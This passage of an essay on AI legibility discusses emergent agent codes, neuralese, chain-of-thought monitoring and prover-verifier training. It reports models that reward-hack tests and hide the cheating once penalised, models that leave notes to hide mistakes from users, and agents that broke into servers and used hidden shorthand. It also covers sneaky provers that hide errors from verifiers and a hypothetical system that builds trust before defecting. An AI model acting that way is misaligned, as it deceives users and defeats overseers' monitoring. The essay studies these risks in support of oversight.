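The effect of length depended on density, which Wang and colleagues measured as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words, so dropping a "that" raises it. Longer answers about money led to fewer complaints of confusion when they were sparse and more when they were dense. The health conversations didn't show this pattern, so it may not be general, but it makes sense because a reader can puzzle out one sentence like the one about the rain margin but will probably give up on a page of them.

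Users who were trying to learn about an unfamiliar financial topic had 2.57 times the odds of complaining that an answer confused them, while those looking up a simple fact had lower odds than other users. People who consult a system that knows far more than they do will often be trying to learn about something unfamiliar too.

These are correlations, and users who quietly gave up may have left no sign. The conversations also took place about a year before Clark and colleagues collected their texts, so they can't show whether the newest models confuse people more. Repeating the study with 2026 models would be useful.

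### Messages between agents

In all of these conversations, the model was writing for a human reader, real or simulated. But AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly write to one another. Their tasks can succeed even if no human understands the messages.

Researchers have known for years that programs can invent efficient codes that people can't read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two programs played a game in which they had to invent a language for asking and answering questions about an object's shape or colour. They solved the game almost perfectly, but when the vocabulary was large enough, the answering program ignored the questions and gave every object its own symbol.

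Unlike those programs, which started with no language, today's agents start with English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents would abandon it. In their main task, as described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours, has fallen ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger at its side, who can observe the symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine. The other plays a doctor on the telephone, who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse the longer they take to communicate, and the agents play many rounds. The researchers also had agents play a spot-the-differences game.

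*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an instruction between AI agents that began as a full English sentence. Several rounds later it had shrunk to five characters, "@D8fB", and the other agent still acted on it. The paper reports that nobody had told the agents to encode their messages and that they had no reason to hide them.

Five characters are plenty for this, because the 94 visible characters on a standard English keyboard give 94⁵, or about 7.3 billion, possible strings. But the agents lost the redundancy of English, which people rely on to notice mistakes. If the dam system wrote "opem all four gates", the operators would see the slip and know what it meant, but "@D8fC" written by mistake for "@D8fB" might be a valid order to open a different gate.

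Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that three conditions mattered for a new language to arise: pressure to be brief, a "postmortem" between rounds in which the agents could agree on conventions, and a strong underlying model. Developers control the first two, so they could make such languages less likely by not penalizing agents for every word or by removing the postmortem, though either change might make the agents worse at their work.

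Once a language existed, it spread more easily than it had formed. New agents learned it by seeing it in use, as did weaker models that couldn't have invented it. This is a problem for a human who has to take over from an agent halfway through a job, as Schmidt Sciences points out, because the earlier messages would be useless to them. But if a weak model can learn the language by watching, so can a model that people have better reasons to trust. That model could translate for overseers, though they would then depend on its translations.

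The languages were also compositional, meaning the agents built messages from reusable parts. People are more likely to work out such a system than a code with a separate symbol for every object, like the one from 2017.

Emergence, an AI company in New York, placed its agents in simulated towns with dozens of locations, where they held jobs, earned money and voted on changes to a constitution. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports that the experiment ran eight models together for 16 days, and that in some towns people couldn't decipher up to half of all messages. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that the agents used shorthand and gave existing words new meanings.

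The "up to half" figure comes from the worst towns and depends heavily on who was reading. Someone who opens the transcripts on day 12 will understand less than someone who has followed them since the first day. When a reader judges a message unintelligible, we learn that an outsider got lost, but very little about how long it would take to catch up. A more reliable measure would give readers a fixed amount of earlier conversation and ask them to predict what the receiving agent does next.

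SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) rejects the popular interpretation of the experiment. Its main example is the phrase "the ledger remembers", which an agent running on a Mistral model used to warn colleagues that the town records what they do and will consult the record. Agents used the phrase more than 5,000 times. Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, read the transcripts and was reminded of *Finnegans Wake*.

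One sentence is enough to explain "the ledger remembers" to an outsider, so "jargon" seems a fair word for it. People also create jargon under similar pressure. In the nineteenth century, merchants who paid for telegrams by the word bought codebooks in which one word stood for a whole sentence, and anyone with the book could read the telegram.

The description fits "@D8fB" less well, because knowing English will not help a reader who sees it for the first time. It is still a shortened English instruction, though, and someone with the messages from every round might be able to trace how it got that way. For oversight, keeping the equivalent of the codebook matters more than whether linguists would call the result a language. That means saving the agents' messages from the beginning, including the debriefings in which they agree on terms. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, says in the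 SmarterArticles piece that people may be able to observe everything the agents write and still not understand it.

The messages between GlossoGen's agents became unreadable even though the agents had nobody to hide from, so an unreadable message isn't by itself a sign of secrecy. The claim that agents invented a language "to shut humans out" goes further than this evidence. But the same drift can accompany real misconduct. Schmidt Sciences cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation and developed shorthand on a hidden message board. Agents could also use a language designed to avoid oversight, which would need different defences.

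People can keep some control over an invented vocabulary if they design for it. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers in Brussels and Namur had AI agents invent words for 37 datasets, on subjects from the chemistry of wine to planets outside the solar system. The agents changed their words and the concepts behind them depending on whether each exchange succeeded. Every word stayed tied to a typical pattern in the data, which people can inspect.

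This suits machines that measure things that are hard to describe in English, such as the distances a laser scanner records. Two dam systems might invent the word "wabo" for a certain combination of readings on the twenty gauges. The operators wouldn't know the word, but they could look up which gauges it referred to and how high each reading had to be.

### Reasoning without words

"@D8fB" is still text, so people can search for it and count how often it appears. In neuralese, a model's reasoning or messages are internal numbers that never become text.

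A model that writes a chain of thought repeats the same steps for every word. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through many layers. From the final vector, it calculates a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and begins again. The model may have computed a great deal before picking that word, but only the word itself goes back into the first layer.

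In one form of neuralese, the model feeds its final vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a word, so that step produces no text. When two agents communicate this way, the first passes its vectors to the second, which continues from them as if it had produced them itself.

A vector can hold far more information than a word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has space for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. No model is likely to use all that space, but a model that reasons in vectors doesn't have to commit to one word at each step. If the readings at the dam fit both seepage and a faulty gauge, a vector can represent both possibilities at once, whereas a written chain of thought has to take them up one at a time.

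*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley were trying to translate agents' internal messages in 2017, and that Meta's Coconut paper showed in 2024 that a model could reason without turning its thoughts into words. For that paper, Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old and small model, to replace its written steps with vectors. It got 97.0% right on logic puzzles with many branching paths, compared with 77.5% when it wrote its steps out. On school mathematics it did worse, getting 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

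The gains look larger when several agents work together. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. They also generated between 70.8% and 83.7% fewer tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. The agents were experimental, but a company that pays for computing by the token would notice even a fraction of that saving.

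It's much less clear how far leading models had moved in this direction by late 2026. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that developers are building models that increasingly reason internally without spelling out their steps. He also warned about agents communicating in neuralese but, Scribner notes, he didn't identify the agents or say how common this was. Scribner also cites a story in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, which reported that recent breakthroughs involved techniques that reduce what some models reveal about their thinking.

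A model can reveal less of its reasoning without using neuralese. It might write a shorter chain of thought or do more work within each step, as all such models do to some degree. The firm evidence for neuralese still comes from controlled experiments, and only the developers could establish how much neuralese their products use.

### What people can learn from a chain of thought

Losing the text would matter because people sometimes find things by reading it that they can't find any other way. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave an example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model in training had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems, and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, but 60% when it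 could see only the first model's actions.

The researchers then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating. It continued to cheat but largely stopped writing about it. Training a model to have innocent-looking thoughts can therefore hide misbehaviour without stopping it.

People can also learn from the notes that models leave for themselves. According to Scribner, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. The instructions were in summaries that models use to continue a long task when they can't keep the whole record in view. If the models had passed on vectors instead of text, someone would have had to decode them before reading the instructions.

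But readable reasoning may still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen only an argument for the hinted answer.

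These two results are compatible. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it needs the text as working memory for a long calculation, as Korbak and colleagues explained. Readers should therefore be more likely to catch a plan with many steps than a simple bias. If the dam system had to combine nine days of readings from twenty gauges, much of that work would probably appear in its chain of thought, but a tendency to agree with the last inspector's suggestion might never appear. The models in both studies are now old, and a more capable model can probably do more before it has to write anything, which would leave less for readers to find.

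Even a faithful chain of thought is little use to someone who can't get through the dense style that Clark and colleagues describe. The writing may be denser there than in the answer, because users often never see the chain of thought and raters may not judge it.

### Rules for readable reasoning

Microsoft has responded with a draft code of conduct that, according to Scribner, forbids its models to use neuralese for reasoning or for communicating with other AI systems. The rule is fairly easy to apply because Microsoft's engineers can check whether their software passes text or vectors between agents, although outsiders would need access to the system to confirm it.

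A ban on vectors wouldn't cover "@D8fB", which is text, or help with a chain of thought that left out the Stanford professor. The principle of legibility in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus is broader because it concerns whether people can understand what an agent did. It would rule out "@D8fB", but somebody would have to decide which people must be able to understand and how much time they have to do it.

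One test is to have another model reword each step of the reasoning in plain English, then let the first model continue from the new wording. If it does just as well, it probably wasn't relying on meanings that only it could read. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that rewording made little difference to the accuracy of models at the time. Agents that relied on a code such as "@D8fB" would fail this test unless the rewording model knew the code.

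Researchers at the leading laboratories have mostly made recommendations. Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urge developers to consider how a new design or training method would affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues advise against training the chain of thought to look good, even if that means tolerating some objectionable thoughts in it. In its new Model Spec, OpenAI also tells GPT to make its actions legible, but this doesn't commit the company to any particular design.

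Readable reasoning costs money. If the July 2026 figures held for commercial systems, a company that kept its agents using text would wait four times as long for each task and pay for several times as many tokens. Clearer English would cost even more, because the difficult features that Clark and colleagues found mostly save words.

Competition makes it harder for a company to give up neuralese. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks companies and governments will need to coordinate to solve it. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has an interest in rules that also bind his rivals, but the problem is real. If Microsoft alone gives up neuralese, its customers can move to a competitor that hasn't.

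The possible loss of accuracy is a harder objection to answer than the cost. Suppose a dam system that reasoned in vectors would detect 19 out of 20 failing foundations, and one that reasoned in text would detect 18. A strict rule requiring text would miss one more failing foundation in every 20. The rule might still be worth having if the written reasoning let engineers catch enough of the system's other mistakes. That has to be measured, and the result could differ between dams and software, for example.

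How much speed matters also varies a great deal. The operators have from Tuesday until Friday, so they would lose nothing if the system took four minutes instead of one. Agents that exchange thousands of messages an hour have much more to gain from dropping English, and people are least likely to read those messages anyway. A rule that covered only advice to people would sacrifice little speed, but it would leave out most of the messages between agents.

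## Clear instructions without reasons

The instruction "Open all four spillway gates by noon on Friday" is easy to understand, unlike dense prose or a private code. But the operators don't know why they should open the gates, so they need another way to judge whether the instruction is a good one.

### What people can do with an instruction

People can carry out a clear instruction without knowing the reasons for it. Someone on the night shift who has never studied soil can open four gates when told to. The great attraction of instructions is that people can benefit from a system's ability without having it themselves.

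They can also refuse, but this can be risky for them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice trials in which an AI had flagged a problem on a scan, a radiologist had seen nothing wrong, and the patient was seriously harmed. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time over a missed brain bleed and 78.7% over a missed lung cancer. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Real courts would see a biased sample of refusals, because nobody sues a doctor who was right to overrule the AI. An operator considering keeping the gates shut has the same worry, and may open them mainly to avoid blame.

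An instruction is easy to log because it specifies an action and a deadline. Years later, an inspector can find out what the system told a dam's operators to do and whether they did it. It's harder to find out whether they should have. If they opened the gates and the dam survived, it might have survived anyway. Once they obey the warning, nobody can see what would have happened with the gates closed, which would have been the best evidence of whether they needed it.

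Doctors are better placed, because they see many patients and can compare the ones they treated with the ones they didn't. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they make that comparison. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. Each patient had a label, supposedly from an AI, predicting high or low sensitivity to a new drug, but the labels meant nothing. The physicians decided whether to give the drug to each of 60 patients and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

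In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47 for the others. The correct rating was zero for both. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable when nobody knew the disease, but this justifies the prescriptions better than it justifies the ratings. A table of four numbers, recoveries and failures with and without the drug, would have shown that the drug had no effect. The operators' log is likewise of little use unless somebody does the calculations.

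### What an instruction leaves out

The instruction to open the gates leaves out side effects. The operators know about the campsite and can clear it, but they may not know that lowering a lake quickly can make the upstream face of an earth dam slide. This happens because the water inside the embankment drains more slowly than the lake, and the lake no longer presses against the slope. The same nine words could come from a system that has allowed for this or from one whose developers trained it only to watch the foundation.

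The operators also can't tell what aim the instruction serves. A system that minimises the chance of the dam failing and one that minimises the owner's legal costs might both tell them to open the gates on Friday. If the last campers refused to leave, the first system would still tell them to open the gates. The second would tell them to keep the gates shut, since the owner might be liable for drowning the campers but not for a dam failure that its insurers had classed as an act of God. That would be a late stage for the operators to find out which system they had.

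Some errors take months to appear. If draining the lake leaves the farms without irrigation in August, Friday's log entry will still record a success, and people may not think to correct it.

A correct instruction can also be the answer to the wrong question. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people can't just ask for answers and leave the understanding to others, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. In mathematics, Cohn's subject, outsiders seldom ask the question whose answer would help them most. The operators could have had the same problem if they had asked the system only when to open the gates. An engineer who understood the seepage might have asked whether they could start lowering the lake gently on Tuesday and spare the campsite.

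### When review lowers accuracy and still pays

Reviewers who see instructions without the reasons for them will approve some bad ones and reject some good ones. An invented example shows how to weigh these two mistakes.

A system issues 1,000 instructions and 950 of them are right. If people carry them all out, they have 950 successes and 50 failures. Now suppose that reviewers check every instruction first. They catch 40% of the 50 errors, which is 20, and put each of them right. They also wrongly reject 5% of the 950 good instructions, which is 47.5 on average, and each wrong rejection counts as a failure:

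950 + 20 − 47.5 = 922.5

Review has cost 27.5 successes, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would abolish it. But suppose a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection. Counting each wrong rejection as 1, the costs are:

without review: 50 × 10 = 500

with review: 30 × 10 + 47.5 × 1 = 347.5

So review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. With these reviewers, it is worthwhile whenever a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong rejection (47.5 ÷ 20), ignoring the reviewers' wages.

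The answer changes if the system improves and the reviewers don't. If 990 of 1,000 instructions were right, the same reviewers would catch 4 of the 10 errors and reject 49.5 good instructions. Even if a missed error did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good instruction, review would raise the total harm from 100 to 109.5. A company would then do better to save its reviewers for the instructions that could do the most damage.

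At the dam, rejecting a correct order may do more harm than obeying a mistaken one. Obeying a mistaken order to open the gates floods an empty campsite and some fields, while rejecting a correct one could flood the valley. If a wrong rejection does ten times as much harm as a missed error, the original reviewers raise the total harm from 50 to 505. Operators should therefore be quicker to obey an order to open the gates before a storm than an order to keep them shut during one.

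*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures to replace the invented ones. It analyses more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, in which people received an AI's recommendation and then decided for themselves. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

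In 1,000 cases there would be about 210 disagreements in which the AI was right and 130 in which it was wrong. People would reject about 139 of its right answers and about 104 of its wrong ones, so they would do slightly worse than if they always obeyed. Their judgement would still be worth having if acting on a wrong answer did about a third more harm than rejecting a right one.

Berger and colleagues recommend another arrangement, in which a person and the AI decide separately and, if they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But the tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers. On the same 1,000 cases, they would let through about 69 wrong answers in disagreements, while people with advice would let through 26. If each of those did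 ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the more accurate arrangement would do nearly twice as much harm overall. It also suits the dam badly. No engineer has noticed anything wrong, so two engineers working on their own would probably both vote to keep the gates shut.

### People working with stronger systems

How much people add depends heavily on whether they are better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination did 0.46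 better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In recognising birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was also 73% accurate, but people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. The hotel review result is the better guide for a system more capable than its users.

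Those were mostly older systems, but the pattern has lasted. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and used AI agents to search for and read the studies. Drawing on 420 papers, they found that people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, with larger gains where the AI explained itself. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, though the close match with their earlier work is reassuring.

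In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could correct a stronger AI system. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct side would have raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points over the AI alone. Choosing the more confident side raised it by 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. GPT-5-mini was a small model, and a better one would probably leave people less to correct.

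Forecasting gives similar results. According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human expert's predictions about new ventures with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the model alone. That study combined the forecasts after they were made, whereas Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people work with a model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The scores measure squared error, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 25.

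People alone scored 14.7 and the four models averaged 5.5, where lower is better. Of the 42 people who worked with a model, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 10.4. They can't have copied it faithfully, because the weakest model scored 7.1. Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Another nine argued a question through with the model and scored 3.8. The groups are tiny and Ming sorted people into them afterwards, so these habits may not have caused the scores. But checking an AI's answer against a hunch is what many organisations mean by human review, and here the people who did it scored worse than people without AI.

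The most encouraging evidence on instructions without reasons comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommended treatment. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Chance could explain the improvement over physicians without AI, but the improvement over always following the recommendation is far too large to be due to chance.

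When the recommendation was poor, the physicians often chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. One physician wrote that the AI made them think longer because they felt as if someone was judging their decision. Lists of options to consider or avoid didn't help as much. So a definite instruction can make experts think harder, even without reasons. But these physicians were better than the AI at these cases, as the people were with the birds.

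Doctors rely on AI more when they know less about a case. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians wrote treatment plans and then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendations. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in familiar primary care cases, but only 7.5% in specialist ones. Deferring to the AI doubled their agreement with guidelines in the specialist cases, from 30.2% to 60.4%. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases. The scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours an AI that lists everything, but the physicians did leave out some of its suggestions.

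People given AI advice also become less willing to admit that they don't know. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering people money for correct answers made them override the advice more often but didn't restore their willingness to suspend judgement. The operators need that willingness on Tuesday, because admitting that they don't know would lead them to telephone another engineer.

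### Trusting a record

Without reasons, the operators' best evidence is how well the system has done before. Sometimes that is enough, and they don't need an explanation for every instruction. Suppose the system tells them every evening how far to open one gate to keep the lake at a steady level overnight. Over ten years it would give about 3,650 instructions. Everyone could see the result each morning, and a bad instruction would waste only a little water.

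People often trust advice on little evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Some of them might have trusted the software even without the first ten suggestions, but ten correct suggestions are a very short record on which to trust a system.

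Programmers, too, may accept suggestions partly out of habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a program that predicts, before a suggestion appears on the screen, whether the programmer will accept it. It was right 92.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had often accepted earlier ones, or if earlier ones had often been accepted in the same project. This could be habit, or the suggestions may be better on some projects than on others.

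Even a long record provides little evidence about rare disasters. If the system's instructions caused one every 3.3 years on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in ten years. To rule out a rate of one disaster per century with the same confidence, the operators would need about 300 years without one, and the dam and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

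A system can also have a good average and still do poorly in the cases that matter. If 980 of 1,000 past instructions were routine and 20 were emergencies, a system that got every routine instruction right and half the emergencies wrong would be right 99% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues found something like this with their sepsis system. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original doctors had done, but the advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors most want help. The dam operators should keep a separate score for emergencies, and could test the system on past emergencies at other dams, provided it didn't already have information about how they ended.

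None of this helps much if the system behaves differently when the stakes rise. A system with aims of its own would have good reason to predict overnight lake levels accurately until the operators trusted it with something it wanted. An honest system would build up the same record, so the operators couldn't tell from the record which kind they had. Even without a plan, a system that had learned to please its operators might give them sound advice for years and then hold back a warning because acting on it would be expensive.

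### A power plant that nobody understands

Some instructions have no track record to support them. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest essay on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, imagines an AI that designs a fusion power plant on principles no human has thought of. The plant would produce one terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors. Robots are ready to build it, and people have to decide whether to approve it.

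Sahai points out that nobody has run a plant like this one, so the usual grounds for confidence are missing. The AI might supply a mathematical proof of safety, and Sahai sees no reason for people to redo that work by hand if the AI does it more reliably. But a proof holds only within a model of the plant. Someone has to ask whether the real materials behave as the model assumes, what experiments support that assumption, and where the energy goes when the plant shuts down. Sahai wants communities of people to understand the answers before construction starts.

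An AI could take on those questions too, and make the decision. Sahai calls this a serious position and, citing a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, admits that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision. The objection is that "decisions of enormous consequence" would then rest on reasons that no human community understood. People already accept many things they don't understand, such as bridges and vaccines, but they can rely on other people who understand these things and can argue about them, which wouldn't be possible at Sahai's plant.

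Even so, the time needed to understand an AI's ideas may become hard to justify. Sahai imagines research groups spending a term or a year on each important set of ideas, with AI systems to help them. Meanwhile, other power stations would go on burning coal and gas, and a country that let its AI decide would have cheap electricity sooner. The AI might also produce its next design before anyone had understood the last. Sahai answers that, because each person can only learn so fast, society should train many more people for this work and keep them available as a "deployable intellectual reserve". That would help with a few very large decisions but couldn't keep up with thousands of small ones.

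Medicine offers some support for acting without an explanation. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully agree on how general anaesthetics work. But doctors built up evidence about anaesthetics one patient at a time, and though each failure was terrible for the patient, they learned something from it before the next operation. The first trial of a terawatt plant would risk far more, because the plant would release as much energy each second as about 240 tonnes of TNT.

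That suggests asking the AI for something else, which is consistent with Cohn's argument. If the principles work at a smaller size, people could ask for a plant a thousandth as large, build it in a remote place and run it for several years. They would learn less than by understanding the design, and a small plant might not reveal how a large one fails. But they would have some evidence of their own before approving the next plant.

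The dam operators have only until Friday, so they can't run a trial or spend a year studying. For anyone to understand the foundation by then, the owner must have trained and paid them through all the years when the system reported nothing alarming.

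## Reasons that people can check

The operators would be much better off if the dam system gave them an argument they could test by Friday. The system's warning may be based on twenty gauges and ten years of readings, so the operators need a shorter argument that they can follow and whose mistakes they would notice. Researchers have tried to train models to write arguments like that, mostly about school arithmetic, where the researchers already know the answers.

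### Convincing a weaker checker

In their 2024 experiments, Kirchner and colleagues first tested a model from the GPT-4 family without such training, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct did so reliably for solutions the model wrote before it was rewarded this way. With later solutions they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

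To prevent this, the researchers had two models play a game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover tries to write either correct solutions that the verifier accepts (the "helpful" role) or wrong solutions that the verifier accepts anyway (the "sneaky" role).

Each round of training starts with a fresh verifier. The researchers train it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. They then train the prover, in both roles, against this verifier. In the next round, the new verifier also learns from the solutions that fooled the old one.

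Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the top two are 1.5 and 0.5 above it. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, the prover earns 1.5 points for the first and loses 0.5 for the second. It loses a full point for each of the other two, even if they are correct, because they didn't convince the verifier. A sneaky prover with the same four solutions would lose 1.5 points for the first and gain 0.5 for the second.

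Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. Suppose a tank holds 80 litres, loses a quarter of its water, and then loses another 10 litres. The sneaky prover might write 80 × ¼ − 10 = 10. The arithmetic is right, but 80 × ¼ is the amount the tank lost, so the answer should be 80 − 20 − 10 = 50. In one of the paper's own examples, the mistake is also in turning the words into an equation.

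The training made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge, even though no person had taken part in the game. By the end of training, people could judge these solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model. But in a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. So the same training also produces a model that is good at hiding its mistakes, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to hide them.

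How well the method works depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar verifier. Nobody knows where people would fall on this scale when checking a system much more capable than they are.

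Training a model to write legible solutions also made it less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It means twice as many wrong answers, but the trade can still be worthwhile if people catch more of them. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, and people catch 95% of the helpful prover's 400 errors but only half of the other model's 200. With the helpful prover, people miss 20 errors instead of 100, but they also get 200 fewer right answers.

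Both models need to train on problems with known answers, and nobody has a set of those for dams. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions in subjects with known answers will also write them in subjects without, but they tested only one kind of problem. They also point out that some conclusions are hard to support in words. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write down an argument that it is their friend's. An experienced inspector may recognise a dangerous wet patch in much the same way.

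### Leaving the explanation to a second model

Some of the legibility tax may arise because the prover has to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. It can't use a method that helps it solve the problem but looks like nonsense to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and training another to write it up.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tested this idea in 2026 with small, old models. The solver, trained only to be correct, got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right. When a translator rewrote its solutions for the verifier, accuracy was 56.9%. A single model trained both to solve the problems and to write for the verifier, roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done, got only 22.3% right.

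The result is impressive, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Kirchner and colleagues' model lost about a quarter of its accuracy, while this version of their method lost more than half. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the combined model couldn't think before it began its proof. The researchers observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could follow them.

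The translator must keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer too convincing. Ideally, a wrong answer would come with a visibly bad argument, and the operators would see the weakness in the system's case for opening the gates.

The paper calls a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of translations did. Matching the answer is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver found it.

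### Rewarding the wrong answers

Kirchner and colleagues could punish convincing mistakes because they knew the right answers. Developers often have to rely on human approval instead, and people may approve of a wrong answer that is well argued.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to take advantage of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that a program imitating human judges would score highly. One model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Another wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments and gave them the passage and three minutes for each argument. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

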